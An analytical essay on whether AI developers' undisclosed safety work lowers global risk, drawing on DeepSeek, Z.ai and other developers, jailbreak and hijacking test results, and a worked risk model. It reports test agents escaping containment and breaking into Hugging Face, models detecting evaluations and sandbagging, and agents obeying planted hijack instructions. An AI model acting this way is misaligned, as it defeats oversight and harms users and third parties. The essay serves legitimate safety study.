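# Does Undisclosed Frontier AI Safety Work Reduce Global Risk?

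## What undisclosed safety work is, and why it is disputed

Undisclosed safety work is safety research, testing, safeguards or incident analysis that an AI developer has done but not made public. People who study AI risk disagree about how much this work is worth, and they often cannot tell whether a given company has done any. The first example is a Chinese model released at the end of 2025.

On December 1, 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released the language model V3.2. The technical paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reports that the model reasons about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, and that a variant called Speciale, which spends more computation on each answer, reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek evaluated V3.2 on nineteen benchmarks, which test knowledge, mathematics, programming, web search or tool use. None measures whether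 the model could help someone do serious harm. The paper briefly mentions "human alignment" training, which DeepSeek merged into one stage with training on reasoning and agent tasks, but it does not explain what harms this training was meant to prevent or whether it worked. Its closing discussion of limitations also covers only performance, reporting that V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading closed models, needed longer outputs to match them and handled complex tasks less well.

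That same week, the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that he had found no mention of pre-deployment safety tests, which a developer runs before releasing a model to the public. He thought that if DeepSeek had skipped them, that was extremely irresponsible. DeepSeek might have run the tests and kept the results to itself, he wrote, "but we have no way to know." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, also read the paper and found no claim that DeepSeek had tested the model for safety, nor any explanation of why it saw no need to. A model card for V3.2 that DeepSeek (2026) issued later has sections on general information, the model's properties, distribution, use and data, but nothing on safety tests.

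DeepSeek does claim, in general terms, to do this sort of work. Its undated document *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek* lists among its safety measures an internal risk management system, "model safety assessments" and red-team tests, in which testers attack a model deliberately to find out how it fails. The company also says there that it trains its models on specially constructed safety data. Mint relayed much the same claim in September 2026, that DeepSeek runs safety assessments and red-team tests throughout development. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024, pledging transparency and red-teaming against severe threats. In September 2025 DIGITIMES carried a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had evaluated its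 models for frontier risks and not published the results. DeepSeek did not comment, and the scope and date of that evaluation remain unknown.

None of this shows whether DeepSeek tested V3.2 thoroughly or not at all. The general statement gives no results and names no model, and the reported evaluation, if it happened, came months before V3.2. The misuse risks that DeepSeek names in its statement are privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. A company could diligently test its chatbot for pornography and discriminatory answers, truthfully call this a safety assessment, and never test for the dangers that Hashim had in mind.

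### Open weights and the tests at issue

Hashim's complaint was stronger because DeepSeek released V3.2 with open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves; V3.2 has 671 billion. DeepSeek put them online under the permissive MIT License, so anyone with the hardware could run or alter the model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access to the models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the strength of Chinese developers in open-weight models. Open release is common among these developers, so the problem extends beyond one company.

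A developer that keeps its model's weights private can limit harm by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, watching for abuse and banning abusers. DeepSeek seems to use safeguards of this kind on its own service. Notes on its earlier R1 model, posted online as *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, describe a filter that sends flagged conversations to a second model, which decides whether to retract them. People who download the weights don't get that filter. They do get the trained refusals, but Hashim calls such guardrails trivial to remove from an open model. A developer also can't take back a release. Hashim gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was withdrawn after people discovered it could produce child sexual abuse material, though copies kept circulating.

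Openness also lets outsiders test the model itself without permission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has done so with several Chinese models, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. But this testing can finish after the weights have already spread. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the dates for one case: the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on July 8. If CAISI had found something alarming, the weights would already have been in circulation for three weeks.

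Critics wanted, above all, a dangerous-capability evaluation from DeepSeek before release. This is a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance in cyberattack, biology or escape from human control. Frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the most capable level, commonly report such results in a system card, a document issued with a model that describes its capabilities, risks and safety tests. Hashim used that term for DeepSeek's documentation, but what DeepSeek had published was closer to an engineering paper. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do, such as holding back a release, if a model crosses a threshold.

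Chinese institutions also publish this kind of work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, assesses models in seven risk areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, and AI research that proceeds without human control. The laboratory used a framework it had written with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to analyse each risk by the setting in which a model operates, the source of the threat and the capability that would make the harm possible. Publication is therefore possible in China, though a research laboratory has less to lose by publishing than a company with a product to sell.

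### What a developer can keep back, and from whom

"Safety work" covers several things, and a developer may publish one while it withholds another.

- Test results are the findings of dangerous-capability evaluations and red-team exercises.
- Safeguards are the protective measures themselves, such as a filter or a way of training a model to refuse.
- Research methods are techniques for testing, training or understanding models that another developer could reuse.
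- Incident analyses explain what went wrong after a failure or a misuse. Mint reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot was reviewing how researchers had got its Kimi models to explain assassinations and the production of biological weapons; the findings of that review would belong here.
- Internal procedures settle such matters as who may stop a release, at what threshold, and how the company protects its weights from theft.

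Disclosure can also be partial. A company may share its work privately without publishing it, or publish the work but omit what readers need to judge it.

| Degree of disclosure | Who has seen the work | What everyone else has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Known only inside the company | Staff | The company's word, if it gives one |
| Shown to a regulator | A public authority | The authority's decision, where it announces one |
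| Shown to an auditor or peer | A third-party evaluator or another developer | An outside opinion, so far as the terms allow anyone to publish it |
| Results published | Anyone | Findings, without the means to repeat them |
| Methods published | Anyone | Enough to judge whether the test was a good one |
| Independently reproduced | Anyone | The same result from someone who did not build the model |

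Confidential disclosure means showing the work to a regulator, auditor or peer without publishing it. One possible channel is China's filing system, under which a company registers a generative AI service with the internet regulator before public launch. The rows of the table are not strictly ordered by how much is disclosed. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement may read raw test logs that no published report would contain, and would then know more than the readers of a system card. Much also depends on who pays for the audit and whether the developer can suppress the result.

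Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores many of these degrees of disclosure separately for DeepSeek's R1 model. Eleven of its indicators concern risks, safeguards, security and thresholds. DeepSeek earned a point on two of them, for listing the risks it considered and for naming a safeguard, which was training that rewarded harmless answers. It earned no points for disclosing test results with the release, code for repeating the tests, outside evaluators, the measured effect of the safeguard, protection against theft or thresholds for holding a model back.

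That is a poor record of disclosure, but it is weaker evidence about safety because the indicators count what developers disclose. A developer can earn the point for outside evaluators by stating that it used none, so a zero shows only that the developer did not say whether it used any. The indicator for test results counts only what a developer discloses at the time of release. This may explain an apparent conflict with *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, which describes an evaluation on six public safety benchmarks. DeepSeek may have run those tests before it released R1 in January 2025 and reported them late, or it may have run them only afterwards. Anyone who downloaded the model before the results were published could not have known which.

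### Undisclosed is not the same as unverifiable

Verification here means a check by someone other than the developer that a claim about safety work is true. Publishing a claim does not make it verifiable. DeepSeek says publicly that it does red-team testing, but nobody outside the company can check this because the claim comes without a date, a model or a result. An outside body can also verify work without the public hearing of it. For example, a developer could give a government institute the full record of its biological tests, and the institute could repeat a sample of them and get the same answers. Whether that should reassure anyone else depends on how far they trust the institute.

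Because V3.2's weights are open, anyone with enough computing power and expertise can test a claim that it lacks some dangerous capability. But testing the weights cannot show whether DeepSeek ran a dangerous-capability evaluation before December 1, 2025, what it found, or whether anyone at the company had the authority to stop the release. Hashim doubted that V3.2 was capable enough to be dangerous. He worried about the habit, because some later model will cross a dangerous threshold and someone has to notice before its weights are public.

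Observers explain the silence in different ways. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post argued that Chinese companies would keep their safety work secret even if they did a lot of it, because China would not permit a public debate on the subject. DIGITIMES reported a more commercial explanation from Sarah Sun, who heads the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange. She said Chinese companies avoid advertising risks because models seen as risky have trouble winning acceptance from Chinese regulators and investors, whereas American companies publish risk reports partly to help them raise money. Either account would explain why a company had not disclosed tests it had run, but neither is evidence that DeepSeek ran any.

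How much this matters depends on what safety work is supposed to achieve. It can lower the worldwide risk from AI in four ways:

- It makes the developer's own models less likely to cause harm.
- It teaches other developers, who can adopt a technique or avoid a mistake, a benefit known as spillover.
- It changes what rivals believe about the developer's caution, and so how fast they race; Hashim feared that doubts about China would give American companies a reason to cut corners.
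- It lets governments and other outsiders check a model and respond to what they find.

A developer can make its own model safer without telling anyone, but it is much harder to see how a rival could learn from an experiment it has never heard of. The value of undisclosed work therefore has to be judged separately for each of the four, by asking how much risk the work removes when outsiders cannot see it and how much more it would remove if the developer showed it to someone.

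The other question is what outsiders can fairly demand that a developer show, to whom, and whether the same demand applies to American and Chinese companies. Knowing the effects of undisclosed safety work would not settle this question. Suppose DeepSeek tested V3.2 thoroughly in private and found nothing to worry about. Its silence would then have done little harm to the people who used the model. Hashim could still object that DeepSeek had made an irreversible release and left everyone else to take the model's safety on trust.

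## What private safety work does for a developer's own models

A filter that stops a chatbot from helping someone grow a dangerous pathogen protects the people who would have caught the disease, whether or not the developer ever writes about the filter. Similarly, a model that a company abandons because its testers found something alarming can't hurt outsiders, even if they never learn that it existed. This direct protection is the best reason to give undisclosed safety work some credit, and it applies equally to Chinese and American companies.

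Private safety work protects people only if it changes the model or the decision to release it. If a test finds a danger but the developer changes neither, people are as exposed as before.

### From a test to a safer model

A developer usually starts by having testers try to bring out a model's full ability, for instance by having it try to break into a practice computer system. If the result is worrying, the developer adds safeguards and asks red-teamers to attack them. Someone with authority then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to launch the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares leading companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks describe tests during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development or deployment if the safeguards are insufficient.

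It is often unclear how a test result should affect a decision. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues try to make the connection clearer using a hypothetical developer. Its red-teamers estimate how much effort an attacker would need to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses that number to model the overall risk. The risk estimate goes out of date after launch, because people find new jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) and more people try them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore proposes that the developer keep measuring the risk, for example by paying outsiders who report jailbreaks, and strengthen the safeguards if the risk becomes unacceptable.

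Apart from paying outsiders, a company could do all of this in secret. Companies do sometimes act on what they find internally. Bengio (2025) notes in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that three leading developers put stronger safeguards on new models in response to their internal testing. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Attackers would have had just as little access to the weights during those two weeks if Z.ai had not announced the delay.

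The sequence can fail at any step. The company may never run the test, as Hashim suspected of DeepSeek, or it may run a bad one. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers need to test a model before and after they add safeguards, because the first test shows what the model can do and the second shows whether the safeguards hold. A developer that tests only the finished model may record a low score on biology because the model declined to answer, and conclude that it knows little.

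A company can also get a worrying result and release the model anyway, or apply a remedy that doesn't work. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory found such a remedy when it updated its risk tests in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection against AI agents picking up unsafe habits as they add to their own memory and tools. A company that added such reminders without retesting would believe it had solved the problem.

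### What open weights do to a safeguard

A developer that gets all of this right can still lose the benefit by releasing the weights, because downloaded copies run without the developer's filters and users can remove the trained refusals. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI tried only prompts, and someone who altered the weights would meet less resistance.

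Some protection does survive an open release. If a developer privately trained its model to resist hijacking, that training would go on protecting people because users would want to keep it. In a hijacking attack, someone plants instructions in an email or document in the hope that another person's AI agent will read and obey them, so the victim is the person running the agent. Refusals, by contrast, protect third parties from the user, which gives a malicious user good reason to strip them out.

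Keeping a dangerous ability out of the model would also help, since users would then have to train it back in. There may be unpublished Chinese work of this kind. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the podcast host Nathan Labenz describes a presentation given around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The speakers proposed confining hazardous abilities to separate parts of a model, which could then be switched off or removed. He found no paper on it. The method might work poorly, but if a developer could remove those parts before publishing the weights, this undisclosed work would have a lasting effect.

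Labenz also reports a Chinese argument that Americans worry too much about model weights. Chinese regulation applies to the service people use, and the leading models are so large that few people can run one at home, so the argument is that safeguards belong with the business that hosts the model. That seems right for harms that depend on ordinary users, such as a chatbot encouraging someone in a psychological crisis. It is less convincing for a biological or cyber attack, where a few determined people could rent the hardware. Labenz thinks Chinese officials are comfortable with open release partly because they could pressure cloud companies at home to delist a model. He says no other government has the same capacity, so a release that China could perhaps undo inside its borders would be permanent everywhere else.

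An open-weight developer therefore does most of its useful safety work before release, when it decides what the model should be able to do and whether to publish it. Those are the decisions outsiders are least likely to see.

### Whether hidden work shows in the product

If a company has quietly built strong safeguards, its models should be hard to misuse. CAISI tested this for DeepSeek in an evaluation published on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, while the American reference models complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow a hijacker's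 instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran the weights locally, so the tests bypassed any filter on DeepSeek's own service. The US government also wanted a particular answer, and the Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as a demonstration that "American AI dominates."

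A later test by the research nonprofit FAR.AI partly answers both objections. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested V4 Pro, DeepSeek's newer model, through the company's official programming interface. They asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorism. V4 Pro refused every direct request, but under three different attacks it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every area and kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Someone had already shared one of the attacks on social media for use against V3.2, and it worked on V4 Pro unchanged.

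DeepSeek's model refused every direct request, so the company had evidently done some safeguard work. But this work deterred only people who would give up after one refusal. DeepSeek also hadn't effectively fixed a weakness that anyone at the company could have read about online.

The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 are more mixed. CAISI gave the model 30 malicious cyber requests, each with a clearly stated harmful or unauthorised purpose, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. When jailbreaks did affect its answers, the answers often became less detailed. But it never refused during ten agentic tasks, each up to 300 messages long, that required it to develop working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded those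 answers for compliance and detail, but not for correctness.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by SaferAI, another nonprofit, where it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. The two cyber findings are compatible because GLM-5.2 seems to refuse openly malicious requests much more often than dangerous tasks with no stated motive. A cautious attacker would therefore leave out the motive to make a refusal less likely.

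CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including the filters on the companies' servers, but tested GLM-5.2 as someone would run it at home or on a rented machine, with no added filter. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker can obtain, but it provides little evidence about how well Z.ai guards its own service.

GLM-5.2 did much better on hijacking. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on it in simulated workspaces containing emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI also had an automated system develop new attacks against a single task. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not as long as the closed American ones. Z.ai had reported no results on resistance to hijacking. The resistance could be a by-product of a generally more capable model or the result of deliberate work that Z.ai never described,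 but it protects users either way.

Other results favour some Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports how reliably eight models refused harmful requests, with a maximum score of 1. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 0.79, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.74 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 0.71. DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.48 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air 0.55, but the lowest score was 0.40, for an American model, xAI's Grok-4. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 scored highest, at 0.93 and 0.90. More recently, Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, tried a three-year-old jailbreak on several Chinese models. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, it worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

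The average gap between the two countries hides much of this variation. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, FAR.AI attacked four leading American models under identical conditions and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and in Grok's weakest area the cost was $24. Labenz argues that without OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the reported difference between American and Chinese models would disappear. Citing Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, he still ranks the Chinese models below Gemini and Grok on resistance to jailbreaks. Google publishes a good deal about its safety work, so an easily jailbroken model doesn't prove that its developer kept its safety work secret or did none.

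The best source on change over time is a monitor run by Concordia AI, the Beijing-based organisation that helped write the Shanghai laboratory's risk framework. Version 2.0, launched on July 19, 2026, covers 47 frontier models and plots each one's capability against its safety in five areas: cyberattack, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It too places OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. An earlier edition, described in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, followed 15 developers in four areas and found that risk had fallen for successive models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and MiniMax after early spikes. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, after version 2.0 came out, its headline was that risk indices had risen severalfold.

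Risk can rise even as safeguards improve if capability grows faster, while a weak model with poor refusals may not endanger many people. On the exploit-development benchmark that CAISI used, GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible steps toward a working attack, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks in a joint American and British test in July 2026. The most capable proprietary models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off. Chinese developers' weak safeguards may have mattered less so far because their models could do less damage. Z.ai's warning about GLM-5.3 suggests that this is becoming less true.

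### What a test of the product misses

These tests measure refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, and some dangerous abilities, which are only part of what a developer might be working on in private. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that companies' safety frameworks prepare for three kinds of risk: misuse through the developer's service, misalignment (a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend) and theft of the weights. Attacks on a released model are mostly relevant to misuse.

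Prompting a model cannot reveal whether a thief could have copied its weights before launch. Theft can matter even for a company that gives its weights away, because it still has unreleased models, including any that it held back as too dangerous. Outsiders also cannot test a model that the company abandoned. If DeepSeek had trained a model and deleted it after finding that it gave real help with bioweapons, the results of every test above would have been unchanged.

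Models that a company uses only in-house are also out of reach, and they can do damage before launch. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the site where many developers post their models' weights. Containing agents during such evaluations is safety work that customers never see.

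Models can also recognise a test. Neo Research put several of them into fictional scenarios that threatened a model's goals or its continued operation, and measured how often the model both noticed the test and adjusted its behaviour. Kimi K2.6 did so in 60% of cases, GLM-5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 17%. The researchers attribute DeepSeek's low figure to weaker reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models. Clement Neo, who co-founded the laboratory, says that Western companies have invested heavily in research on this risk while Chinese ones have concentrated on capability. He may be right, but he is judging the Chinese companies from outside and would not see their undisclosed research.

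Evaluation awareness, as this is known, casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones, because a model that behaves well after detecting a test will look safer than it is. V4 Pro's near-total failure under attack is hard to explain that way. Capability tests have a related weakness, since a model may deliberately underperform, or sandbag, to hide what it can do. The Shanghai laboratory's risk framework includes a test for sandbagging. A developer's private tests have the same weaknesses, so a company could run every recommended evaluation, get reassuring results and still be wrong about its model.

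How much weak safeguards count against a company's hidden safety work depends on what that work was meant to achieve. A company that had spent a year hardening its model against misuse would surely have tried the jailbreaks already circulating on social media, so FAR.AI's result is strong evidence that DeepSeek had no effective private programme of that kind. The same result would be unsurprising if DeepSeek had instead tested whether V4 Pro could help build a weapon, judged that it couldn't, and released it. A developer that plans to release its weights might even decide to put little effort into refusals, because anyone can remove them, and focus on deciding whether the model is safe to release. There is no sign that DeepSeek reasoned this way, but the jailbreak rates don't rule it out.

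### Errors that nobody outside corrects

Hidden work may also be worse than the people doing it think. Developers choose their own tests, and their published results tend to look better than an outsider's. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI had built and kept private so that no model could have trained on the answers. Similarly, DeepSeek's own report made V4 look competitive with the American frontier, but when CAISI evaluated the model in May 2026, it found worse performance on some reasoning and agent tests that the report had left out.

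Those errors overstated the models' abilities, which is what a company wants from a coding benchmark. On a test for dangerous abilities, a company would prefer a low score, so its mistakes are likely to make the model seem safer than it is. CAISI could challenge the coding claims because the developers had published them. If a private bioweapons test used questions that were too easy or ended too soon, only the company's own staff could notice, and they might be under pressure to launch the model.

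Outsiders eventually examined DeepSeek's account of the safety of its R1 model. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on it that September. R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that, in response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including its training data and safety. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, welcomed the precedent and said it is very hard for outsiders to judge a system's risks if its developer keeps most of this process private.

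The review improved the paper, but by the time *Nature* published it, people had already downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, and the review couldn't change those copies. Referees also judge a test largely from its description. *Behind the Paper*, a commentary on the article, calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that all the tests were static. A fixed set of questions can't show how malicious users will adapt.

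DeepSeek found the main problem itself. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that the company's tests of R1 and V3 showed open models to be particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks. CAISI's results two weeks later were consistent with this. Yet nearly every attack that FAR.AI tried still worked on V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, seven months after publishing its findings. A model's weakness therefore doesn't prove that its developer never tested for it.

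Secrecy may improve the quality of safety work in one respect, because a team that writes only for its colleagues has less reason to soften a bad result than one whose report will reach customers and journalists. An outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could preserve some of that frankness and still catch mistakes. For an open-weight model, though, the reviewer would have to finish before the release. R1's referees helped DeepSeek explain the model, but millions of people already had it by then.

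## How safety knowledge reaches other developers

If OpenAI works out how to keep its test agents from breaking out onto the internet and explains the method to Alibaba, OpenAI's own agents stay as well contained as before. Economists call such knowledge a non-rival good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. Knowing how to build a safety filter is also non-rival, although the chips that run the filter are not, since a chip that is busy checking OpenAI's traffic can't check Alibaba's. A developer that keeps safety knowledge secret may protect a commercial advantage or keep it from people who would abuse it, but everyone exposed to other developers' models goes without protection they could have had.

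### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. One developer has two candidates for a new safety method but only enough staff to develop one. The first relies on details of its own systems, and the developer would keep it private. It would halve that developer's risk to 1% and bring the overall risk to 8.7%. The second is weaker but more general, and the developer would publish it. If it cut every developer's risk by a fifth, to 1.6%, the overall risk would be 7.7%.

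The weaker method reduces total risk more because all five developers use it. Halving one developer's 2% risk removes one percentage point. Five developers would match that by each cutting their risk by 0.2 points, or a tenth, so the shared method does better once it cuts everyone's risk by more than about 10%. Often a developer could both use the stronger method and share it. If publishing it cut the other four developers' risk by a fifth, and the developer still halved its own, total risk would fall to 7.2%.

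The answer changes if one developer accounts for most of the risk. In the right-hand column below, one developer has an 8% risk and the other four have 0.5% each.

| Chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe | Five developers at 2% | One at 8%, four at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No new method | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| One developer (the riskiest, if they differ) privately halves its own risk | 8.7% | 5.9% |
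| A shared method cuts everyone's risk by a fifth | 7.7% | 7.9% |

A shared method would now have to cut every developer's risk by about 40% to match private work by the riskiest developer. But the riskiest developer may not be the one doing the work. If one of the four careful developers privately halves its own risk, the total falls only from 9.8% to 9.6%. If it instead publishes a method that only the riskiest developer adopts, and that developer's risk falls by a fifth, the total falls to 8.3%.

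Publishing also achieves little if the method doesn't transfer. With five equal developers again, suppose the general method cuts risk by a fifth, but only for developers who can use it. If only the inventor can, the total risk is 9.2%, which is higher than the 8.7% from private work. It falls to 8.9% if one other developer adopts the method, and to 8.5% if two do. The general method is therefore the better choice only if at least two of the inventor's four rivals adopt it.

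The example treats the five risks as independent, which is reasonable for accidents such as a company losing control of its own agents. It is less reasonable for misuse, because an attacker who fails with one model can try another. Grok 4.5 is far easier to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5, so making Claude even more resistant would do little to stop an attacker willing to use Grok. Where attackers can switch models, one company's private safeguards lower the total risk by less than in the example.

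### What another developer can use

A test result for one model is hard to apply to another. If DeepSeek found that V3.2 couldn't help anyone grow a pathogen, Moonshot would learn almost nothing about its own Kimi K3, which was trained differently and on different data. The main exception is open-weight models. Companies that build products on V3.2 could use DeepSeek's result, at least until they changed the model.

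The test that produced the result is much easier to pass on. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two software platforms for evaluating models, Inspect from the British institute and Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI) from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. An international network of government AI safety institutes used both platforms in a pilot testing exercise. When two laboratories use the same software and methods, each can interpret the other's results and build on them. A developer can publish how it writes and grades its questions while keeping the questions themselves private, so that no model trains on the answers.

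Training techniques also transfer, though a developer may have to retrain a model to use one. Incident reports help other companies with the same weakness, such as a leaky test environment, even if their models have little in common. Failures are worth sharing too. The Shanghai laboratory found that safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection, and knowing this could keep another developer from relying on them.

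Chinese researchers read and build on published Western safety research. Nathan Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in July 2026. According to the notes to his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, the research presented there credited the Western safety groups METR, Apollo Research, Palisade Research, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. One large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that surveys American discussion of AI safety and files a daily report. Labenz also lists Chinese papers that closely resemble Western ones on whether models can copy themselves, whether they behave differently under evaluation and how they deceive people.

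This is good evidence that published work reaches Chinese researchers, but it doesn't show that any company made a product safer as a result. DeepSeek failed to protect V4 Pro against a publicly known jailbreak, which is a reason to doubt that published work has this effect.

Less safety knowledge seems to travel from China to the West than the other way. Labenz found no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua launch, even though Chinese safety research grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026, according to a database kept by Concordia AI. Some of what Western developers miss is therefore already public, and they would gain more from reading it than from demanding further disclosure.

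The unpublished Chinese proposal to confine hazardous abilities to removable parts of a model shows how secrecy can keep developers from learning from each other. Labenz considers it essentially the same idea as GRAM, a method that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic and described in July 2026, and he thinks the Chinese team arrived at it independently. If so, two groups solved the same problem without being able to share their work. But an earlier paper on the underlying technique, called gradient routing, had been public since October 2024, so the Chinese team may have learned from it. In that case, only the Chinese team has benefited so far, because Western developers can't study how its version works or whether it fails.

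Independent discovery also slightly weakens the case against secrecy. Keeping a method private delays other groups by months if they will soon find it themselves, but a method that only one team could have found might never reach anyone else.

### When publication does harm

Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological attack might help an attacker, and a technique for making models follow instructions more reliably might also make them more capable. Suppose a developer in the worked example halves its own risk with a new method, but publishing the method raises the risk at each of the other four developers from 2% to 2.2%. The total risk would be 9.4%, compared with 8.7% if the developer had kept the method private, so publishing would cancel most of the reduction in total risk.

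The usual reply comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program generally tell the vendor, wait for a fix and then publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether the same practice suits AI. The paper responds to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of the staged release borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders needed to study it.

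Shevlane and Dafoe compare how publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain only if they can apply the knowledge and would not have had it anyway. The biggest gains go to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. Defenders must meet the same two conditions, and they also need an effective fix and a practical way to get it to everyone at risk.

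Software flaws do well on this comparison because a vendor can often write a patch and send it to users within weeks. Many forms of AI misuse exploit ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but using it on telephone calls could require surveillance and would sometimes flag real people. An attacker could also train a voice generator against the detector until its output escaped detection.

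"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. It deliberately leaves out most other benefits of openness, including scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so its conclusion doesn't settle whether publication is good overall. The paper also dates from 2020, when the most prominent worry about language models was fake news.

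Their test is still useful for modern safety work, and its result depends on the finding. A developer that learns of a jailbreak against a model on its own servers can strengthen its filters for every user and then publish, as a software vendor would. An open-weight developer can't do this for copies already downloaded, so it has a stronger reason to keep a new jailbreak quiet, although someone else may find it anyway.

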